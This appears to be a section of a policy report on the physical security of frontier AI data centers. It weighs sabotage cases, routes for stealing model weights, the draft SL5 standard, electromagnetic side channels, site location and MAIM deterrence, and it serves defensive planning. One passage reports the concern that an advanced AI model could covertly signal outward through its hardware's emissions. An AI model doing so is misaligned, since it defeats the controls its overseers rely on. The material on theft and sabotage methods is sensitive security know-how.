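Peacetime cases involve much weaker attackers. In April 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. According to US prosecutors, he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". A member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum, and an undercover FBI employee supplied him with fake explosives. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence.

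The plotter never got near the data center, so the case doesn't show how well its fences or guards would have worked. The FBI stopped him because someone noticed what he was writing. The authorities are most likely to catch other amateurs who talk about their plans in the same way, but this would work less well against a disciplined group. He almost certainly far overestimated the effect of his attack, because there are many data centers and their owners keep copies of data in many places. Such an attack could still do a lot of damage, even if it didn't achieve what the attacker expected.

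A few months earlier, on Christmas Day 2020, a man had set off a vehicle bomb on a street in Nashville, Tennessee, beside a building that held AT&T network equipment. He died in the explosion, and the FBI did not find a terrorist motive. Telephone, internet and emergency-call services failed across parts of several states, and AT&T needed days to restore them. The building was a telephone hub rather than a data center, but the bombing shows that one person without any access to a building can disrupt the equipment inside it from a public street.

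Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also reports more capable attackers in the United States. It describes two incidents that national security officials and data center operators mentioned to the consultants Jeremie and Edouard Harris. In one, someone attacked a leading American company's AI data center and stole intellectual property. In the other, an attack on a single component failed, but could have stopped a similar site for months if it had worked. The article names no company, attacker or date. This secondhand testimony suggests at most that public records of sabotage are incomplete.

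### The Gladstone AI estimate

Harris and Harris (2025) heard about these incidents while preparing *America's Superintelligence Project*, which estimates how little it would cost to disable an AI data center. Over 12 months, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. Their firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security.

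In November 2024, the brothers toured a data center that held AI clusters for a big cloud company. Former special-forces operators and intelligence professionals went with them to look for weaknesses. The group asked questions that an ordinary security audit might miss, such as who made the fire alarms and which company built the data center. The brothers later interviewed people in charge of security at other AI data centers.

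One team concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. The lower figure comes from a special-forces operator, who thought that destroying one key component would cost less than $20,000, assuming the attacker had the necessary parts. The upper figure comes from another attack that the team discussed. The recovery time comes from the site's own security lead, who said, "A year? Six months at least."

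Outsiders cannot check any of this because the public version leaves out the component, the method and much of the reasoning. The brothers withheld these details partly at their sources' request, which is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether the price includes planning, scouting and failed attempts, or only materials. They also cannot tell how typical the site was, since the physical assessment rests mainly on one visit.

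The brothers also called the weakness easy to fix. One operator said that simple, cheap additions to the site would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to sites that have made these additions. More expensive versions would remain possible, and Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the security they need.

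Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion exaggerates the imbalance, because the attack would stop the site rather than destroy all of it. Suppose that the investment loses its value evenly over five years. Six idle months would then waste a tenth of it:

$2 billion × (0.5 ÷ 5) = $200 million

This is still about 7,000 to 10,000 times the supposed cost of the attack. On the same assumption, a six-month stoppage at a $31 billion campus would waste about $3.1 billion, not counting repairs or the advantage a rival might gain. Even if the Harris brothers underestimated the price by a factor of 100, sabotage would be cheap for the attacker.

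The 2026 strikes make their figure for recovery time more believable. AWS had not finished replacing its Gulf equipment after six months, and the experts estimated about six months for Yandex. But the strikes are weak evidence about the price, because a military campaign against whole buildings differs from a small team's attack on one component.

### Why recovery takes so long

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers are vulnerable because they are large, fixed in place and made up of interdependent systems. Older data centers averaged about 100,000 square feet, or two football fields. The original plan for the Stargate campus in the UAE, now reportedly under review, covered ten square miles. Defending every part of an area that large is hard, particularly against attacks from the air.

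A fixed site also gives an attacker plenty of time to study it. The Sasovo center had been in the same place since 2014, and its employees had publicly shown its equipment in September, a few weeks before the strike. More discretion might have kept some details of the interior secret, but the building itself would have been hard to hide, and frontier campuses are far more conspicuous.

Damage to outdoor cooling and power equipment can stop the chips even if the data halls are intact. In the Gulf, attacks on AWS data centers disrupted power and caused both structural and water damage. Stronger walls around the data halls would not have prevented all of this.

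Replacing this equipment is slow because there are few spares. The Harris brothers found that many critical components had waiting times of several years. The figures below are not strictly comparable, but they give an idea of the range:

| What stopped working | Time to recover | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main functions of Yandex's services | Three weeks | Company statement |
| 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in 2013 | 27 days | Completed repair |
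| Damaged equipment at the Yandex sites | About six months | Experts' estimate |
| The site that Harris and Harris visited | Six months to a year | Security lead's guess |
| Amazon's sites in the Gulf | More than six months, still unfinished in September | Company statement |

The Metcalf repair was relatively quick because workers could fix the transformers. Recovery time depends heavily on whether an attacker destroys equipment or only damages it, and on whether the owner has spares. A developer can buy spares in advance, but a spare stored next to the original may be lost in the same attack.

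### From cloud sites in war zones to training clusters at home

The attackers in 2026 were already at war, so they did not have to decide whether to start one over a data center. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for years, and Iran was at war with the United States when it attacked an American company in neighboring countries. A government considering bombing a training cluster on American soil in peacetime would have to expect retaliation. The number of strikes in 2026 is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often peacetime attacks would happen in Texas or Tennessee.

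In peacetime, a hostile government would have more reason to choose sabotage it could deny or pass off as an accident. The Harris brothers make attribution one of their main goals for this reason. They think no site can be made impenetrable, and want security good enough for the United States to identify an attacker and credibly threaten to respond. Air strikes reveal almost nothing about how well a site could detect and attribute a covert attack.

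The risk a government would accept depends on what it thinks is at stake. The Harris brothers expect AI data centers to become priority targets if states come to see advanced AI as a decisive weapon. People who consider AI an important but ordinary industry will find this far-fetched. The 2026 strikes do not settle the disagreement. Ukraine described its attacks as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. KSL reported that the Ukrainian attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, but the sites also supported payments, transport and much of the Russian internet.

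The evidence about repairs applies more directly, but it needs some adjustment. An American developer would not face sanctions on chips and could probably make repairs without fear of another strike the following week. The government could also give it priority for scarce parts, which the Harris brothers think would shorten the wait considerably. But the developer would need far more equipment than Yandex did. A frontier site can use ten times as much power as Yandex's three damaged sites together, so ordinary stocks of spares might not be enough.

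Many of the cloud customers in Russia and the Gulf needed particular data, and some of it is gone for good. By contrast, AI developers save copies of a training run, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, so after an attack on a training cluster they could resume from the latest one. Model weights take up only terabytes, compared with the 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost, so developers can easily keep a copy elsewhere, although each copy gives spies another chance to steal the weights.

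Finding somewhere to resume the run is much harder. Yandex and AWS customers could move because each needed only a small share of the computing power available elsewhere. A developer whose largest cluster has stopped may need a gigawatt of linked chips, and nobody keeps that much idle for a competitor. An attack on a training cluster could therefore delay its owner for closer to the six months or more needed to replace equipment than the three weeks Yandex took to restore its services. It would probably harm fewer members of the public than an attack on a cloud site.

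An advantage of a large campus is that an attacker may disable only part of it. At Kaluga, Yandex lost several modules rather than the whole site. If an attacker disabled one of eight equal buildings on a campus, the developer could restart from a checkpoint with seven-eighths of its computing power, as long as the remaining buildings could still work together. But if all eight depended on one substation and the attacker disabled that, the developer would lose all its computing power there until electricity returned. The number of separate power, water and network connections at a site is therefore a better guide to the likely damage than the size of the campus.

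## How much does location matter for stealing a model?

Location matters very little for theft over a network but much more for a close-access attack, in which a thief breaks in, removes storage, taps a cable or picks up signals leaking from the equipment. As developers make their networks harder to break into, thieves have more reason to come to the site, so a good location becomes more valuable.

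### Theft over a network

A hacker can break into a developer's network from another continent. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists, 20 exploit software, passwords, access controls or the model itself, and these work wherever the cluster is. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, and another three, such as eavesdropping, often require someone to get close. The other eight work through suppliers and people. These counts don't show how often thieves use each method.

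The weak point may also be far from the cluster. RAND traces a breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, to outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws there. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said both went unfixed for months. This is one person's account, but if it is right, no choice of site would have helped.

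An attacker can steal a model's abilities without copying its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson include this method, called model distillation, among the threats to AI data centers. Anyone who serves a model to the public faces this risk, wherever the machines are.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The sheer size of the weights helps the defender. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each takes up two bytes. A full copy is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second:

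16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

| Route out | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| Limited connection | 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| Tightly limited connection | 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |
| Fast portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |

A developer can make theft of a model over the network much slower by installing hardware that limits how fast data can leave the cluster. At 10 megabits per second, the security team has more than two weeks to notice the theft, and the model will probably be obsolete before the thief has all of it if the limit is 100 kilobits per second.

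These times are a little optimistic. A thief might accept a somewhat worse copy that uses half a byte for each weight, which would cut the 18.5 days to 4.6. A fast connection also helps a patient thief avoid attention, because using only 1% of a gigabit connection still provides 10 megabits per second.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The effect on legitimate work probably depends on what the cluster has to send. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words of English text every second, which is plenty for many uses. But a developer sending a backup of the model to another site would have to wait the same 18.5 days as the thief.

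Network limits don't stop someone from copying the model to a portable drive that fits in a pocket. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying the model to a drive is about 800 times as fast as sending it over the network. The tighter the limit, the more the developer depends on controlling who can reach the machines and what they carry out.

The limits do not protect algorithmic secrets either, because a 10-kilobyte file of code crosses a 10-megabit-per-second connection in eight thousandths of a second. For this reason, Thiergart considers these secrets much harder to secure than weights.

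### Theft at close range

A large training run produces many copies of the model that a thief could steal. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint, which lets a developer restart an interrupted run, is also a portable copy of the model. It recommends guarding checkpoint storage as closely as the most privileged computer systems.

Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key. But chips must process unencrypted data, so someone who can tamper with a running machine may be able to bypass the encryption. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor. In 2024, however, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use.

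Technicians also need to enter a training cluster constantly to bring in new parts and take away broken ones. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Any drive that leaves the building could hold a checkpoint. For SL5, RAND recommends supervising everyone who enters, inspecting devices routinely, and preventing even authorized staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

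A site with controlled land and nearby guards makes it harder for an outsider to get in, tap a cable or leave a listening device by a wall. These protections do much less to stop a technician who is already allowed inside from smuggling out a drive.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks of a site

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, released the first draft of a standard for stopping these thefts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out additions to NIST's SP 800-53 and focuses on measures that a developer has to plan years ahead.

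The draft is meant to stop the state operations at the top of RAND's scale. It is mainly intended for a developer close to automating AI research. Such a developer may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

The draft also covers more than RAND's 2024 study. It is meant to protect research code and the data going into and out of models, as well as weights, and to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

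All protected work takes place on an air-gapped network, though the developer's own sites may connect to each other over encrypted links. The network contains weight enclaves, the only places where anyone may train, run or study the protected models directly. Staff must test and digitally sign all code before it runs in an enclave, and they can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed and run by AI models take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

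Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The draft gives no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat. An enclave must be in a single facility, and anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows has to carry it out on encrypted drives. The limit makes theft over the network slow, but it also means that people handle drives containing model weights. The security of those drives depends on the encryption, the building and the couriers.

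The buildings follow an adapted version of ICD 705, the US rules for secret facilities. Every machine and workstation on the protected network has to be in a "Red Zone," which has these requirements:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Enclosure | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them |
| Entry | Vestibules with interlocking doors that stop people from following others in |
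| People | Two specially vetted people present at all times; everyone else needs an escort |
| Devices | No wireless equipment, cameras or microphones |
| Alarms | A response within 5 minutes for open storage or 15 minutes for closed storage |
| Cables | Hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves the zone, even if it is encrypted |
| Emanations | Shielding around the zone, and shielded racks for machines that process protected models |

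Several of these requirements affect the choice of site. The 15-minute limit applies when staff lock secret material in approved containers before leaving. A cluster that trains day and night always has weights in its machines, so the five-minute limit would probably apply, and the developer would need guards on the campus or right beside it. The draft also calls for layers of protection outside the Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, and for developers to consider them when choosing a site. A building that opens onto a public street has little room for them.

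The cable rule affects large campuses most. If an enclave's machines occupy several buildings, every cable that carries enclave traffic between the buildings needs a protected conduit. A compact layout would make this easier at a campus like Abilene, which has eight buildings.

The building's security matters so much partly because the chips do not yet have their own protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers exclude these attacks from the threats their security features are designed to handle. Chips with such protection could eventually make the site less important, but chipmakers need to include it before they finalize a design, and developers can't add it to chips they already own.

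### What a developer can't add later

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is much too short to build a new campus, so a developer that wants this option has to choose the site and build much of the protection before knowing whether it will need SL5.

The building and its shielding are the hardest parts to change. The draft calls for designing protection against emanations into the construction as far as is practical. Harris and Harris think that existing data centers probably can't be retrofitted to SL5. An AI security expert they interviewed estimated that even SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities. They accept that in an emergency the United States might have to upgrade existing sites as best it could.

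Land can also be hard to add later, because a neighbor may already occupy the space around the building. Guards, inspections and rules about devices are easier to add. A developer unsure about SL5 could therefore start with what is hard to change, such as land, layout and shielding, and postpone some of the running costs.

In the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a finished site meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The person signing may be tempted to overlook a defect, because they work for a company with billions of dollars of chips sitting idle until the site is approved. An outside inspector would have less reason to do so, but a private developer can't simply order a government inspection.

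### Offices count as part of the site

The protected network may include offices far from the cluster, and Thiergart and colleagues give San Francisco as an example. Any office with access must meet the same requirements as the data center, so its staff would work without phones in a windowless Red Zone, behind the same kind of doors. An office without a weight enclave would not need the enclave's additional protections, such as shielded racks.

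This rule limits how much a developer can gain by moving only the cluster. If engineers can reach the protected network from an office in the city, a spy can target that office instead of the cluster in the desert. A developer that meets the standard in both places can keep its engineers in the city, which matters because Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade them to move to a remote site.

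For algorithmic secrets, the office may matter more than the cluster. RAND's study of how to protect these secrets lists 44 attack methods, compared with 38 for weights. Harris and Harris argue that eavesdropping is easier in cities, where spies can hide their equipment in the general noise and pass off their activity as ordinary business. They would move both the research and the computers to new facilities far from dense urban areas. Their argument is mainly about where people talk, so a remote cluster run from a city office would get little of the benefit.

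### Can a spy copy a model from its emanations?

A computer's power use, radio emissions, sound and vibration change with the work it does. Someone who records these signals can sometimes reconstruct the computer's data from them. People disagree about how much of a frontier model a spy could recover this way.

Harris and Harris summarize, and then dispute, the usual view that the signals carry too little information to reveal a whole model but could reveal a decryption key. If a listener could recover 1,000 bits per second without errors, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second, while the 16 trillion bits in the earlier example would take about 500 years. To use the key, the spy would also need an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen drive or a tapped cable.

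Harris and Harris think this view underestimates what states can do. They consider it plausible that some states can extract weights directly "under certain conditions", but they redacted the passage that supports this. The only evidence they share is a live demonstration in which an attack reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power use. An architecture contains far less information than the weights, so the demonstration fits the usual view just as well.

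Published research is at an early stage. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first proof of concept for detecting this kind of leakage in the "far field" from a graphics chip running a language model. The chip was a consumer RTX 4090. The far field is the region where a signal has separated from its source as a radio wave. At high frequencies it can begin less than a meter away, so the result does not mean that someone could listen from across the street. Detecting a leak is also much easier than recovering a trillion weights from it.

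The usual view has a weakness because it treats the leak as a single slow connection. A cluster has thousands of chips leaking at once, and a model in service uses the same weights over and over, so a listener could combine many recordings. But the chips' signals overlap and would be hard to separate. A model in training is probably harder to copy this way than one in service, because its weights change at every step.

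RAND's experts also disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, the broader category that includes reading emanations. SL4 protects against only the simplest emanation attacks, while SL5 adds measures such as deliberate noise and time delays. On the public evidence, a developer has good reason to protect its keys but little basis for judging the risk of direct weight theft. Harris and Harris are probably right that only people with access to intelligence secrets can estimate that risk properly.

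### Distance or shielding?

A developer can weaken the emanations that reach listeners by keeping them farther away or by shielding the equipment. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a listener ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the power. The draft standard calls for racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies.

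| Listener's distance | Rack shielding | Power received |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | None | 1 (for comparison) |
| 100 meters | None | 1/100 |
| 1 kilometer | None | 1/10,000 |
| 10 meters | 100 decibels | 1/10,000,000,000 |

In this simple model, a developer relying on distance alone would have to keep listeners 1,000 kilometers away to get the protection a shielded rack provides at 10 meters, and no site on land offers that much distance. Distance helps less against signals that travel along power cables or pipes, which is one reason the draft also requires dedicated power conditioning.

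Shielding at this scale would be a huge job, however, because a cluster the size of Colossus 2 has roughly 10,000 racks, each of which needs openings for power, coolant and data cables. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or how to classify Red Zones by their exposure to emanations, and they set no minimum distance from the public.

A kilometer of controlled land provides 40 decibels more protection than 10 meters does, so the owner of such a site might reasonably accept less shielding on its racks than a developer with a neighbor across the street. But the owner would have to keep listening devices off that land and have it searched for them.

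Thiergart and colleagues give another reason for shielding. An advanced AI model might be able to send messages out secretly by varying its machine's emissions. Nobody would need to break into the network to receive them, but there would have to be a receiver within range.

### A data center built only to run models

A developer could also reduce the risk by building a data center with far fewer functions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run finished models but don't train them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable and called for more research on how to serve models at that level. It now argues that these facilities have so few functions that developers could build them with proven technology.

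The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode that lets questions in cannot also let weights out. Answers still have to leave somehow, so the design uses mathematical proofs to check that the rules for exchanging data between parts work as intended. It also keeps the hardware and software minimal, because every extra feature is something else an attacker could try to exploit.

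The slides in Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describe what appears to be the same project, whose designers gave up a lot of convenience. The service would be intermittent, and users would have to tolerate delays. The software would be fixed, with no networking. Few people would work on site, with strict limits on what anyone could bring in. Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

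RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. Most commercial customers would not accept intermittent service. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that the facilities are ready to build still needs a practical test.

Only parts of the design would work for a frontier training cluster. Researchers change their software constantly during development, and technicians have to replace failed hardware too often for a nearly empty building to be practical. A developer could train a model in an ordinary cluster and then move it to one of these facilities for sensitive work. But that would protect only the copy inside, not weights a spy had already taken from the training cluster.

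## Is a remote site safer than one in or near a city?

A remote site is usually easier to protect against spies and intruders than one in or near a city, and an attack on it would harm fewer bystanders. But it is farther from police, firefighters and repair crews, and it tends to depend on longer power and gas lines. Distance from a city gives the machines almost no protection against a state with missiles or long-range drones.

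Most large American sites fall somewhere between the two extremes:

| Site | Surroundings | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Many data centers close together in suburbs about 30 miles from Washington | A shared regional grid, with diesel backup |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | A converted warehouse on the southern edge of a city of about 600,000 | Includes gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi |
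| Stargate, Abilene | A purpose-built campus beside a city of about 130,000, some 150 miles west of Fort Worth | Two grid substations, and gas turbines on the campus |

### Land, neighbors and strangers

The main advantage of open country is cheap land for stand-off distance. Take an invented campus one kilometer square, whose owner wants to keep outsiders half a kilometer from every part of it. The owner needs the campus itself, a strip along each side and a quarter circle at each corner:

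1 + (4 × 1 × 0.5) + (π × 0.5²) ≈ 3.8 square kilometers

That is nearly 700 acres more than the campus alone. Some parcels in northern Virginia have sold for more than $3 million an acre. The extra land would cost about $2.1 billion at that price, and about $7 million at $10,000 an acre. The owner of a $30 billion campus could probably afford either. The bigger problem in northern Virginia is that roads, homes and other data centers already occupy the land.

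A buffer of half a kilometer helps against vehicle bombs and people trying to pick up emanations. It does very little against drones, since one flying at 100 kilometers an hour crosses it in 18 seconds.

Strangers are also easier to notice in open country, where someone parked near the fence has few ordinary reasons to be there, than in a suburb, where they could be a neighbor or a delivery driver. This advantage is smallest during construction, when thousands of builders may be coming and going. Developers often start using the first buildings while they are still putting up the others, so training can begin while the builders are still on site.

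Neighbors can also attract attackers. Microsoft runs a cloud region exclusively for the US Defense Department from data centers in northern Virginia, according to The Intercept (2026). An enemy of the United States therefore has a reason unrelated to frontier AI to strike the area. Remote places can have the same problem. For example, the US Air Force keeps B-1 bombers at Dyess Air Force Base in Abilene.

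A site in a built-up area is also harder to defend against air attack, because debris from whatever the defenders shoot down can fall on people or buildings. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that debris from a downed drone damaged the Amazon data center in Bahrain in March 2026.

### Police, firefighters and repair crews

A remote site can rarely count on outside police to arrive in time to interrupt an intruder. At 80 kilometers an hour, a police car covers less than seven kilometers in five minutes, even if no time is spent checking the alarm and dispatching the car. Police can sometimes reach a city site in time, but the first patrol officers to arrive may be unable to stop a trained team. A developer worried about such a team needs its own guards in either place, which makes the distance to the police station less important. That distance matters most for developers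 that rely on cameras and calling the police.

A city fire department is hard to replace at a remote site. It can send many engines within minutes, while many rural American departments rely on volunteers. A remote gigawatt campus might need its own fire crew, especially if it stores fuel.

Repairs are easier to start near a city. Northern Virginia has a large workforce of electricians and technicians who already work on data centers, and they could begin clearing damage and reconnecting equipment the same day. The difference shrinks after the first few weeks, because a replacement transformer may take months to come from the factory wherever the site is. Delivery is still easier to a site with good rail and road links, since a transformer can weigh hundreds of tons.

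### Power, gas and fiber lines

Nobody can closely guard a hundred miles of power line or pipeline, and a wide buffer around the campus doesn't protect the lines outside it. But the number of separate routes matters more than their length, so a remote site with two lines from different directions may be safer than a suburban one with a single short connection.

Short power lines in a crowded area have their own weakness, because many customers share them and a single fault can affect dozens of sites at once. In July 2024, an accidental fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, suddenly removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

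Losing the fiber connection is less serious for a training run, which can continue if its data is already on site.

Local opposition becomes a security problem if it prevents a developer from building a second power line. Clancy and Naugle warn that an adversary could amplify existing resentment of data centers and the electricity and water projects that supply them. They give no example of this. A remote campus has fewer neighbors who might object, but a long power line to it crosses many people's land.

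### Generating power on site

On-site generation makes a cluster less dependent on distant power lines, but it also adds another critical target at the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists generators, transformers and cooling systems among the components whose loss can take a large cluster offline.

Whether this makes the site safer depends on whether the generators duplicate the grid connection or add to it. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-ten chance of disabling each source. If either source can run the whole site, an attacker has to disable both to stop it:

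0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the site needs both sources for full power, losing either one slows it down:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Two sources can therefore make the site a tenth as likely to stop or almost twice as likely to lose some power. These figures hold only if the sources fail independently. If both feed the chips through the same switching equipment, an attacker might need to disable only that equipment.

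Abilene is in between. Its 824 megawatts of IT power require about 990 megawatts in total, assuming the low end of Epoch AI's range for cooling and other overheads. If the one-gigawatt substation failed, the smaller one could provide 200 megawatts, and the gas turbines have a capacity of about 360 megawatts according to permit documents. Together they could run a little over half the campus. At Memphis, having turbines across the state line means the owner has to protect a second site and the connection between the two.

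Gas turbines also need a pipeline, and gas is difficult to store in large amounts. Diesel is easier to store, but a gigawatt of diesel generators would burn about six million liters a day, or roughly 200 tanker loads. Diesel is therefore practical for hours or a few days, while a destroyed substation might take months to replace. A developer that only trains models may not need much diesel, since it can save a checkpoint and restart later.

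On-site gas turbines give saboteurs another target, but they are probably worth having at a remote site if they can run most of the cluster alone and their pipeline follows a different route from the power lines. However, developers usually install turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so they may use all of that capacity to run more chips and keep none in reserve.

### The case for keeping clusters away from cities

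The best-known strategic argument for remote sites comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect states to threaten to disable rivals' most dangerous AI projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

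*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone controlled AI far better than human scientists might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes. Knowing this, each state would avoid the most threatening work. The paper's main example is a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human researchers.

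A data center's location affects how many people an attack on it could kill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore adopt the Cold War principle of city avoidance, keeping likely targets away from population centers. In 1962, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at enemy forces rather than cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities too. An attacker can spare cities only if its targets are far enough away from them.

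Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states might limit escalation by demonstrating in advance that they would strike only data centers, not population centers. A remote cluster would make that easier to believe.

### Does a remote site invite attack?

A site's distance from a city could also make a government more willing to order a strike on it. A government that would hesitate to kill hundreds of people in Memphis might accept the deaths of a few night-shift workers at a remote site.

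The laws of war could have a similar effect. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data center serving both civilians and the military can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that strikes on such sites risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. A strike on a remote site would be easier to justify because fewer civilians are nearby, although customers who lost essential services could still suffer.

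Suppose a strike would kill 200 people at a city site and 20 at a remote one. Moving the cluster to the remote site would reduce expected deaths unless it made a strike at least ten times as likely. But the developer would lose its machines at either site, so even a small increase in the chance of a strike would leave it worse off.

Escalation could matter more than either of these effects. If one strike in a hundred led to a war that killed a million people, each strike would cause 10,000 deaths on average, and the difference between 200 and 20 deaths would hardly matter. Avoiding cities would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance that a strike escalates by a larger factor than it raised the chance of a strike. Nobody has good evidence about either change.

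The 2026 attacks, such as Ukraine's strike on Balakovo, suggest that bystanders do little to deter a country already at war. They might do more to deter a peacetime attacker, which would be trying to avoid a war. But a developer that chose a city for this reason would be using its neighbors as a shield. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

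### Would the threat work?

Several critics doubt that MAIM would prevent a race to build superhuman AI. Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. The first objection is weaker for frontier training than for AI in general, since only a handful of sites have close to a gigawatt of computing power.

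It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps that a rival may not be able to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that an attacker would have to fear retaliation, possibly nuclear, even for a cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that firing missiles at a data center would risk nuclear escalation.

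The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit worried about human extinction from AI, thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. MIRI admits the sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they only slow a rival or push it toward less dangerous research.

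These objections are good reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, but they weaken the case for building away from cities much less. Governments might attack a cluster for other reasons, as they did in 2026, and a remote site would still put fewer people nearby at risk.

The disagreement matters more for how well to protect a site than for where to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. A developer that has spent $30 billion on a campus would probably prefer Mazarr's advice.

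### Burying or hardening a cluster

A developer can't move a cluster out of danger, so it can only try to bury, harden or hide it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use becomes heat. If water carried away the 1,246 megawatts from Colossus 2 and warmed by 10°C on the way, the site would need:

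1,246,000,000 watts ÷ (4,180,000 joules per cubic meter per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 30 cubic meters per second

That would fill an Olympic swimming pool about every 80 seconds. The water can circulate in a closed loop, but the heat still has to escape, normally through a large area of coolers on the surface.

Burying a cluster could protect its chips from many conventional weapons, but an attacker could still stop training by destroying the coolers or the power supply. Protection against theft might be the better reason to build underground, since a site in rock can have few entrances and the rock weakens many of the signals a spy might record.

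Hardening equipment on the surface is probably more practical. An owner can put walls around transformers, divide coolers among several yards and store spares elsewhere, all of which is easier on open land. The data halls are harder to spread out because many of the cables between racks reach only about 50 meters, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Even so, spreading out the coolers so that one hit can't disable them all would be a real improvement over a compact suburban site.

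### Hiding a cluster

Most research on hidden data centers is about whether a country could secretly break an AI treaty, but it also shows what a foreign intelligence service could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts. It cites a test in which an image classifier missed only four sites in its sample, all below that size. Colossus 2's IT power is about 125 times the 10-megawatt threshold.

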